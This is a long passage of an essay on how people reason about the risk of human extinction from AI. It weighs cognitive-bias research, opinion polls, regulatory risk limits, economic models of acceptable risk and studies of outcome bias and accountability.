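Everyone who fears extinction by AI learned about it from descriptions, while hundreds of millions of people know AI as a harmless tool that answers their questions. This research could explain why readers of doom scenarios worry too much, or why users of chatbots worry too little. In a survey of 1,221 American adults by Chapman University in April 2026, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους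 φόβους*. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio said he couldn't tell whether familiarity leads to trust or whether people who like technology were optimists to begin with. Neither possibility is much evidence about extinction, because a person can use a chatbot many times without learning how a superintelligence would behave.

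### When the error may be sound judgment

Gigerenzer has long objected that psychologists judge answers by the wrong standard and then call them errors. In the experiment that introduced availability, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) asked whether letters such as R appear more often at the start of English words or in third place. Most people said at the start, which was wrong because the experimenters had used only consonants that are more common in third place. Most consonants are more common at the start, so people who gave that answer were following a rule that usually works.

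A more famous example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Asked to rank statements about her, 89% of one group of undergraduates thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replies that people use the word "probable" in several ways, and may sensibly take the question to be about which description suits Linda.

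The conjunction fallacy has survived several experiments designed to explain it away, including one in which students bet real money on rolls of a die and 65% picked a sequence that could not be more likely than another they were offered. Yudkowsky says it has survived every such experiment, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found a way to reduce it. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each of two descriptions, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Many people can therefore follow the rule when the format makes it easy to see, and a critic should try rewording a question before concluding that someone can't reason.

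The bird study has a similar problem. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared whether the birds would survive as a species had good reason to give much the same answer in each case.

### How well the experiments have held up

Researchers have reproduced some of these effects more reliably than others. The gap between learning from descriptions and learning from experience is real but usually smaller than the 36 percentage points in the choice between the two losses above. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) combined many studies and found an average gap of about 10 points.

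Richard Carson's 1997 review of surveys like the one about birds found that people usually offer more for larger benefits, but their offers often grow far less than the benefits do. In a study of drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, people offered four times as much money to remove a risk that was 600 times greater. It is therefore safer to say that people respond too weakly to scale than that they ignore it.

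The evidence on probability neglect is weaker. Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that students would rather have $50 than a kiss from their favourite film star, but preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money. Richard Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in laboratories around the world and didn't find the effect, but they did not repeat the electric shock experiment.

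Stories about one person may also matter less than people think. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) found that people gave $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found little or no difference.

Bystanders did better in real street conflicts than in the smoke-filled room experiment. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to help when more people were present. A critic who uses the smoke experiment to argue that people ignore AI risk because others do should know that it doesn't describe all emergencies.

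### What people think about extinction

Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports some of the first. The researchers asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought the second difference was greater, because people could recover from the loss of 80% but not from extinction.

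Most people disagreed with him.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children and nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, among people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. Every change to the question had a clear effect in both countries, except that the increase for the American sample in the question about children was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.059).

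The 23% doesn't prove scope neglect, because people who chose the first difference were following the number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. These people gave less weight than Parfit to people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about how much those people matter. The experiment does show that many people don't think about the long-term future unless someone mentions it.

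Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *How important is the end of humanity?*, asked how much people want to do about human extinction. The peer-reviewed version, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. But people thought the chance would need to be about 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Arguments did little to change how much they thought preventing extinction mattered compared with other issues.

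The respondents considered extinction a priority and wanted society to spend much more on preventing it, but they didn't put it above everything else. A worried person might find that ranking absurd, since a 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average. But someone can hold the respondents' view consistently if she doubts that more spending would help. If she thinks the money would greatly reduce the risk and still ranks the risk below minor problems, scope neglect becomes a better explanation.

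### Whether stories of doom crowd out present harms

Critics of people who worry about AI risk often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

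The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Whatever they read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

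Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI to share out. It doesn't settle whether stories of doom divert newspaper space, research money or ministers' time, because they measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. A government office with ten staff has a fixed amount of time, so work on one AI risk could still take time from another.

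### What the polls can show

Opinion polls show that worry about AI is common, but most of them can't show that it is excessive. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one.

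In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI poses such a risk. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could truthfully say they were somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do, so the 73% may include many people who agree with the XPT's experts or even its superforecasters. We can't call them biased towards alarm without knowing how likely they think extinction is.

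The question also prompts people to think of AI as a threat. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were, which makes it harder to blame the worry on ignorance of technology. In another poll, YouGov listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and asked people about their concern only if they hadn't called extinction by AI impossible, so that nobody had to accept the danger to answer.

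*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They may not care, as the title says, but some may instead have been expressing dislike of AI, thinking of a time centuries away, or doubting that politicians could do anything about it. If a voter thinks extinction by AI is more likely than not in her lifetime, and believes a government could prevent it, it is fair to ask her why it isn't among her two main issues.

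Landymore (2026) offered a simpler explanation of public fear in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. He reported a Politico poll as showing that Americans were "buying" what AI leaders say about their technology. Yet 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Landymore may be right, since people can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits to a danger, but a poll about fear alone isn't enough to show that he is.

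A Russian poll in November 2026 illustrates how easy it is to explain a reaction to AI risk by a bias. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, rising from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. We might suppose that older people fear what they don't use, but if the young had been more afraid, we might have blamed social media.

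### Making a fair charge of bias

A charge of bias is fair if the critic has looked for the same bias on their own side and can say what an unbiased answer would look like, which way the bias would push people, and what evidence shows that the bias affects judgments about AI.

The claim that worried people have seen too many films implies that vivid accounts of doom raise concern, which can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about doom did raise it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most charges of bias lack such evidence about AI in particular. But we have no benchmark for how much concern the headlines should have raised, because some may have told readers something true that they hadn't considered. The effect of five headlines on the public is also weak evidence about why Carlsmith or Hinton, who have spent years on the question, are worried.

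The matching claim that sceptics suffer from normalcy bias is no better as an explanation. A critic could test it by checking whether people who have lived through a disaster take AI risk more seriously than similar people who haven't. Without evidence that they do, the critic has only observed that sceptics are calm and called it normalcy bias.

Overconfidence gives a clearer prediction and applies to both sides. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was correct, they were right 73% of the time, and at odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-tested model, the real odds are probably closer to 20 to 1. By that standard, we should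 doubt anyone who gives either extinction or survival a one in a million chance.

The benchmark here is the person's actual success rate, which a critic can measure on short-run questions, but that rate may not carry over to other people or other questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) found that overconfidence disappeared when people estimated how many of 50 answers they had got right, instead of rating each answer separately. Superforecasters also have far better records than the people in the 1977 study, so applying the 20 to 1 rule to them would be unfair. Yudkowsky applied the lesson to himself. He recalled that he had once given a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and called this "complete gibberish".

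### Why the cause of a belief does not refute it

Even a proven bias doesn't make a belief false. Suppose a man becomes afraid of his home's wiring after watching a film about a fire. The film is a poor reason for his fear, but finding out whether the house is safe requires inspecting the wiring. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Price quotes critics who told the *Washington Post* that claims about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research". If that fairly describes how some people talk, it is a reason to ask them for better arguments, but it doesn't lower the chance of losing control of AI.

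Learning that someone is biased should change how much weight we give their opinion. Suppose a woman with a p(doom) of 2% hears that an expert is alarmed, and thinks his alarm is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 6%. If she then discovers that he would have been alarmed whatever the evidence, she should go back to 2%, but no lower, because his bias isn't evidence against doom. Likewise, if she discovers that a reassuring expert would have been calm whatever the evidence, she should undo any reduction his calm had caused.

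A commentator in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* handled this well. He objected strongly to Emma Hoes calling existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. But he accepted the results, which contradicted a common criticism of people who worry about extinction, and remarked that any bias she had was in the other direction.

The same applies to financial motives, as in the charge that warnings from AI companies are marketing. Exxon paid for the bird study while it was facing claims for damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Courts might have used such surveys to put a price on dead wildlife, so the company stood to gain from evidence that people's answers made no sense. That motive was a good reason to examine the study closely. But critics found the problem with the percentages by reading the questionnaire, and they would have found it even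 if a bird charity had paid for the study.

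## Comparing the risk accepted from AI with risks accepted elsewhere

A critic who can't say how dangerous AI is can still compare a person's attitude to it with their attitude to other dangers. In the New York Times in 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked whether readers would board an aircraft if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Regulators would not let that aircraft fly, and they hold reactors and medicines to far stricter limits. According to this argument, a society that lets companies build advanced AI at such odds is inconsistent.

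According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have in interviews mentioned a roughly 10% to 25% chance of AI catastrophe, while their companies continued to develop AI.

### What regulators allow

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for nearly all workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who must bear a risk for the good of society. HSE regards anything below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. It tolerates risks between these levels for the sake of their benefits, but only if they are kept as low as is reasonably practicable.

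Nuclear power faces stricter targets. Britain adopted a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death as the benchmark for people living near new nuclear power stations. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

Hubinger's 10% in a decade comes to about 1.05% a year if the risk is the same every year (0.9895¹⁰ ≈ 0.9). The table shows three estimates as multiples of each limit, with the tournament's figures spread evenly from 2022 to 2100.

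| Limit on the yearly risk of death | Hubinger, 10% in a decade | XPT experts, 3% by 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK workers, 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| UK public, 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| New UK nuclear stations, 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 | 39 | 4.9 |
| UK "broadly acceptable", 1 in 1 million | 10,500 | 390 | 49 |
| Neighbours of US reactors, about 1 in 2 million | 21,000 | 780 | 98 |

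Hubinger's figure is about 100 times the British limit for the public, while the superforecasters' figure is half that limit. Anyone who uses the British limit to argue that AI is intolerable therefore depends on the higher estimates. But the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above the broadly acceptable level, so the companies would have to reduce the risk wherever they reasonably could.

Aircraft designers work to a limit per hour. Regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If there are about 100 such types, the total is 1 in 10 million an hour, and a passenger would have to stay in the air for about 120 years to reach a 10% chance of meeting one. (Real crashes are more frequent, since many have other causes, such as mistakes by the crew.)

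These limits were never meant for extinction. HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, extinction would have to be less likely than 1 in 800 billion a year, and nobody could show that any powerful technology met that limit. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and calls its limits guidelines to interpret with common sense. The limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Industry uses the document widely, but perhaps not well, judging by the title of a conference paper by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A risk slightly over a guideline could be a matter for judgment, but one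 100 times over it needs an explanation.

### Whether anyone holds both views

There is a contradiction only if the same person holds both views. Britain's nuclear inspectors have not said that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and Altman doesn't set limits for reactors. An official who enforces the 1 in 10,000 limit and agrees with the superforecasters about AI can let AI companies operate without contradicting herself.

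The methods for estimating the probabilities also differ. Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor by tracing how its parts could fail and using records of how often they do. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, and some critics think the 10% is too unreliable to guide policy. An AI executive might therefore say that he can't exceed a limit on a risk nobody can measure.

Safety regulators normally want evidence that a risk is low before they dismiss it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a hazard as significant unless past experience or its own analysis shows that the risk is extremely low. In the early 1990s Britain's nuclear inspectors had to judge reactor shutdown software that nobody could test on every possible input. They wouldn't accept that it would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and they insisted on a simpler hard-wired backup. A sceptic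 can reply that reactor software has an obvious way of causing harm, and that a government which demanded proof of safety against every imagined disaster would allow very little. So the two sides disagree about whether extinction by AI is a real enough hazard that developers should have to prove their systems safe. An executive who has himself put the risk at 10% can't easily argue that it isn't.

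### What people have accepted before

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident records what risks people find acceptable. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it uses what people do as evidence of what they want. Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, that are about 1,000 times greater than the involuntary risks they accept. He also found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they may accept an activity that is eight times as dangerous if it is twice as beneficial.

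By the cube rule, a risk 105 times as great would be acceptable for only 4.7 times the benefit, which would make AI easy to defend. But Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The same risk would then need about 13 times the benefit if voluntary, or 2.2 times if involuntary. They based the involuntary curve on three data points, after leaving out a fourth that Starr had placed arbitrarily. Because the two new curves crossed, they gave no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks.

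Otway and Cohen also objected to Starr's inputs. Part of his evidence was that miners in more dangerous mines earned more, but he treated their whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted ordinary pay of $2 an hour, risk was directly proportional to the remainder. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

A further objection, which matters more for AI, is that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. Likewise, using chatbots and not stopping AI companies doesn't show that the public accepts a 10% risk of extinction. Many people have never heard the figure or don't believe it, and hardly any could refuse the risk.

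Researchers can also measure expressed preferences by asking people directly. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) did this for 30 activities and technologies, and found that people thought most of them were riskier than they should be. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that two groups of lay people ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. Lay people also cared whether a danger was new, dreadful, beyond their control, or capable of killing many people at once, and whether the risks and benefits were shared fairly. Slovic thought experts should respect these concerns instead of attributing them to ignorance.

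An AI catastrophe has all of these features. A person can therefore consistently drive to work and oppose advanced AI, even if she thinks the car is more likely to kill her. Nuclear reactors are a better comparison, because people judge them harshly for many of the same reasons. By those values, the limit on risk from AI should be at least as strict as the limit for reactors, unless AI offers much greater benefits.

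### How much risk the benefits could justify

According to a summary of a talk by the economist Charles Jones, he considers AI fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its potential benefits are so great (Markus Academy, 2023). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks under what conditions we should continue AI's rapid progress or stop it.

How much risk of death from AI a person should accept depends on how much she gains from becoming richer. Suppose a woman spends $50,000 a year and values a year of life at $250,000, and AI will either multiply everyone's spending by ten or kill everyone immediately. If each doubling of her spending adds as much to her well-being as the one before (log utility), she should accept a risk of up to 32%. For a thousandfold rise in spending, she should accept up to 58%. But if each doubling adds half as much as the one before, she should accept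 up to 15% for the tenfold rise, and never more than 17% for any rise.

Jones uses a fuller model, in which growth takes time to make people rich. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) says that people with log utility would accept a 33% risk that AI kills everyone, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less because they gain little from buying more and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

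AI could also lengthen people's lives. If it halved death rates, even Jones's most cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. A simple calculation gives the same result. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year, who also values each future year 1% less than the one before, values the rest of her life at 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 good years. Halving her death rate raises this to about 67, and a 25% risk of dying now brings it back to 50. For someone in his eighties with an 8% chance of dying each year, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of 44%. So even people who agree about the size of the risk may have good reason to disagree about whether to accept it.

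Jones argues that it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills her. It may make a great deal of difference if she has grandchildren, because her cancer usually wouldn't kill them, whereas human extinction would. The difference also matters to anyone who wants humanity to have a future.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that a planner acting for all of humanity, with a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. They get the opposite answer only if well-being can grow without limit as people get richer.

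One reason for the difference is that Jones treats the danger as a single gamble, while Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that starts out friendly and goes wrong later. In my example, a person who would accept a single risk of up to 17% for unlimited wealth, and who discounts the future at 1% a year, should refuse the same wealth if it came with a risk of more than 0.2% every year forever. Economic models therefore don't give a single acceptable level of risk, and an executive who cites Jones's 33% should explain why he thinks people have log utility and the danger will pass.

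Jones has also compared AI with the pandemic, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones estimates that the United States in effect "spent" about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. If that risk were spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even without counting future generations.

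We can't tell from the comparison with Covid which figure to change. Someone who thinks the country overreacted to the virus could make the two figures consistent by saying it should have spent less on Covid. Part of the lost output also came from people staying at home out of fear, which isn't the same as a government choosing to spend the money.

### Consent, irreversible harm and other builders

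Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. An AI researcher who joins a company she believes is dangerous is in something like a worker's position, but a farmer in Bolivia is not, because he had no say in the risk and may see little of the profit. If the benefits of AI are supposed to justify the risk, it is fair to ask whether he will share in them.

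Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can close a reactor or withdraw a drug that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. This is a reason for a stricter limit on AI risk.

The strongest reply on the companies' behalf is that nobody else would slow down if one of them did. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten made this argument about OpenAI, and added that regulation in the United States wouldn't affect other countries. Nuclear reactors can raise the same problem. A serious accident at a French power station could affect southern England, and Britain couldn't prevent that by closing its own reactors.

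Suppose an executive thinks the risk over the next decade is 10% if his company continues and 9.5% if it stops. Continuing then adds half a percentage point, or about 0.05% a year, which is still five times the British limit for the public. But if he thinks the risk would rise to 10.5% without his company, because it is more careful than its rivals, the limit gives him no reason to stop. He can then consistently say that the total risk is intolerable and that he should keep building.

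But every company can say this about its rivals, and they can't all be more careful than average. A fair test is whether the executive would support a limit that applied to all of them. If he opposes it, he needs a further reason, such as a belief that China would ignore it or that the regulators would do more harm than good.

### Applying the test to worried people

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people who say "better safe than sorry" usually consider the danger on only one side. Precautions can also kill people, so a rule that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids both acting and not acting. In 1999 the maker of a rotavirus vaccine withdrew it from the American market after it caused bowel obstruction in about 1 in 10,000 infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, but in poorer countries the disease was killing hundreds of thousands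 of children every year, and replacement vaccines didn't arrive until 2006.

People who want to pause AI should count the patients it might have saved. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could halve death rates, as in Jones's example, a year's delay would mean up to 30 million more deaths. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, on average, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% might well believe that a delay would cut the risk by that much, but someone at 0.38% could not, since even removing the whole risk would only just be enough.

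The calculation favors AI by assuming that it would halve death rates immediately. Many of the people saved would be old and gain only a few years, and the calculation leaves out future generations. But a worried person who rejects it should say which of these assumptions is wrong, because ignoring the patients altogether is the mistake Sunstein describes.

Nuclear war offers another comparison. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%. That makes an average person's yearly risk of dying in one at least 1 in 20,000, about the same as the yearly risk implied by their estimate for extinction by AI. Anyone who calls that risk from AI intolerable because it exceeds the limits for reactors should say the same about nuclear arsenals. She can still campaign only against AI risk, perhaps because she thinks it gets less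 attention or that she can do more about it. But if she thinks the risk from nuclear weapons is acceptable because they deter wars, she is counting their benefits, and has to let the other side count AI's benefits too.

If someone wants to halt AI research over a 1% risk, it is fair to ask whether she would also halt experiments that make viruses more dangerous if she thought the risk was equally high. People who are not worried about AI should answer similar questions. Someone might call the superforecasters' 0.38% negligible but want reactors held to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Spread over the forecast period, 0.38% is about 5 in 100,000 a year, so he is dismissing a risk five times as great as the one he wants to forbid.

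### Mistakes and differences in values

Some inconsistencies are mistakes about scale. *Risk Within Reason* points out that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one 100 times as large. Someone may fear the smaller risk more because she heard about it more recently. If she changes her mind when a critic shows her the two figures side by side, her earlier judgment was a mistake. She could become consistent by worrying either more about AI or less about reactors.

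Other inconsistencies reflect values. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in England. The government then introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although deaths had been rare and it normally required licences only for much more dangerous work. According to HSE, public consultation confirmed that people wanted the change, perhaps because they expect great care from anyone in charge of children. Someone who supports stricter rules for canoeing than for equally dangerous farm work may therefore have estimated both risks correctly.

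HSE describes two principles that lead to different answers about AI. Under the first, everybody has a right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Under the second, we should weigh benefits against costs, with no upper limit on risk. A person who follows the second principle can accept a 10% risk from AI to cure cancer and reject a far smaller risk from a reactor if a gas plant would supply the same electricity more safely. A person who follows the first has to reject both if they exceed the limit. Neither has reasoned badly, because they disagree about which principle to apply.

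Switching principles to suit the conclusion is a fault. If an executive says that nothing could justify exposing his family to a chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, but that the benefits of AI justify exposing everyone to ten times that risk, he has to explain why benefits count only in the second case. He might say that the plant only makes paint, but if he would also refuse a plant that made cancer drugs, he isn't basing his judgment on the benefits.

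People's reasoning about AI risk is easier to check when they say how much risk they would accept. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, as saying that the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept "might be as high as" 2%. The reader found this alarming, but few people in the dispute have stated a limit. If Aaronson came to believe the risk was 5%, he would have to raise his limit, argue that the risk would be no lower without OpenAI, or say that OpenAI should stop.

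## Judging how someone reasoned instead of how things turned out

Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. For example, if everyone is alive and well in 2036, many people will say that Evan Hubinger was foolish to put the chance of extinction above 10%. They will say the same of those who stayed calm if AI has killed millions of people by then.

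### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the same decision 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

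Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect ratings of decisions. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored the outcomes, but all four were wrong.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

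The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people online. Each person read only one ending, so nobody could remember an earlier answer and repeat it. The ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original. People who said outcomes shouldn't count also showed the bias, by about 0.64 standard deviations.

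It is sometimes reasonable to consider the outcome. If we know nothing about how someone made a decision, a bad outcome is some evidence of carelessness. The outcomes of many similar decisions also help us estimate the odds. But neither exception helps much with extinction. Many people in the dispute have published their reasons, so we don't have to guess at them from the result, and extinction can happen only once, so we can't learn the odds from repeated outcomes.

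### What ten quiet years would show

Ten years of survival would be only weak evidence for a low estimate, as the earlier comparison of 10% with 0.38% showed. If we had started with equal trust in two people, one who estimated 10% and one who estimated 0.1%, our trust in the first should fall only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%, and our trust in the second should rise to 53%.

The public is likely to judge by the first ten years anyway. Baron and Hershey point out that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. A government that ignored the warnings for bad reasons and got lucky would probably never have to examine those reasons.

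People who worry about AI risk would have a similar problem if governments listened to them. If a pause in AI development prevented a disaster, their warnings could look like a false alarm, as with the warnings about the ozone layer. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call such predictions "self-negating prophecies".

In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), knowing how a story had ended made people think that ending had been more predictable. After an AI disaster, many people would honestly but wrongly remember having expected it.

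### Answering for the process or for the result

Employers also have to choose between process accountability, which requires people to explain how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, which holds them responsible only for whether it was right.

Tetlock and Mellers give arguments for judging American intelligence analysts by how they reason and for judging them by their results. It seems unfair to punish analysts for events that nobody could have foreseen, and people judged only on results learn to manipulate them. Managers at Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. But rules about process can become a ritual for keeping critics away, and analysts may spend their energy on looking rigorous.

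*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to answer to others improves judgment. Tetlock later said in an interview (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*) that most forms of accountability don't improve it. People think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, and some return to their earlier views once the audience is gone. If they have already committed themselves in public, they put their effort into finding reasons why they were right.

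Few people state a p(doom) under conditions that encourage good reasoning. A researcher at dinner with worried friends knows what the friends think, and an investor on a podcast for AI enthusiasts knows what the listeners think. Anyone who published a number last year already has a position to defend.

An experiment compared the two kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The organisers trained them all in the same guidelines, then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or equally on both. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of each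 volunteer's written explanations.

| What the organisers scored | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Share of readings that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead over the process group grew during the tournament, probably because they kept learning from results what worked. Nobody can learn about extinction that way. The last column is a warning for anyone who judges arguments about AI, because people held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts after reading them improved no more than readers of the other groups' explanations.

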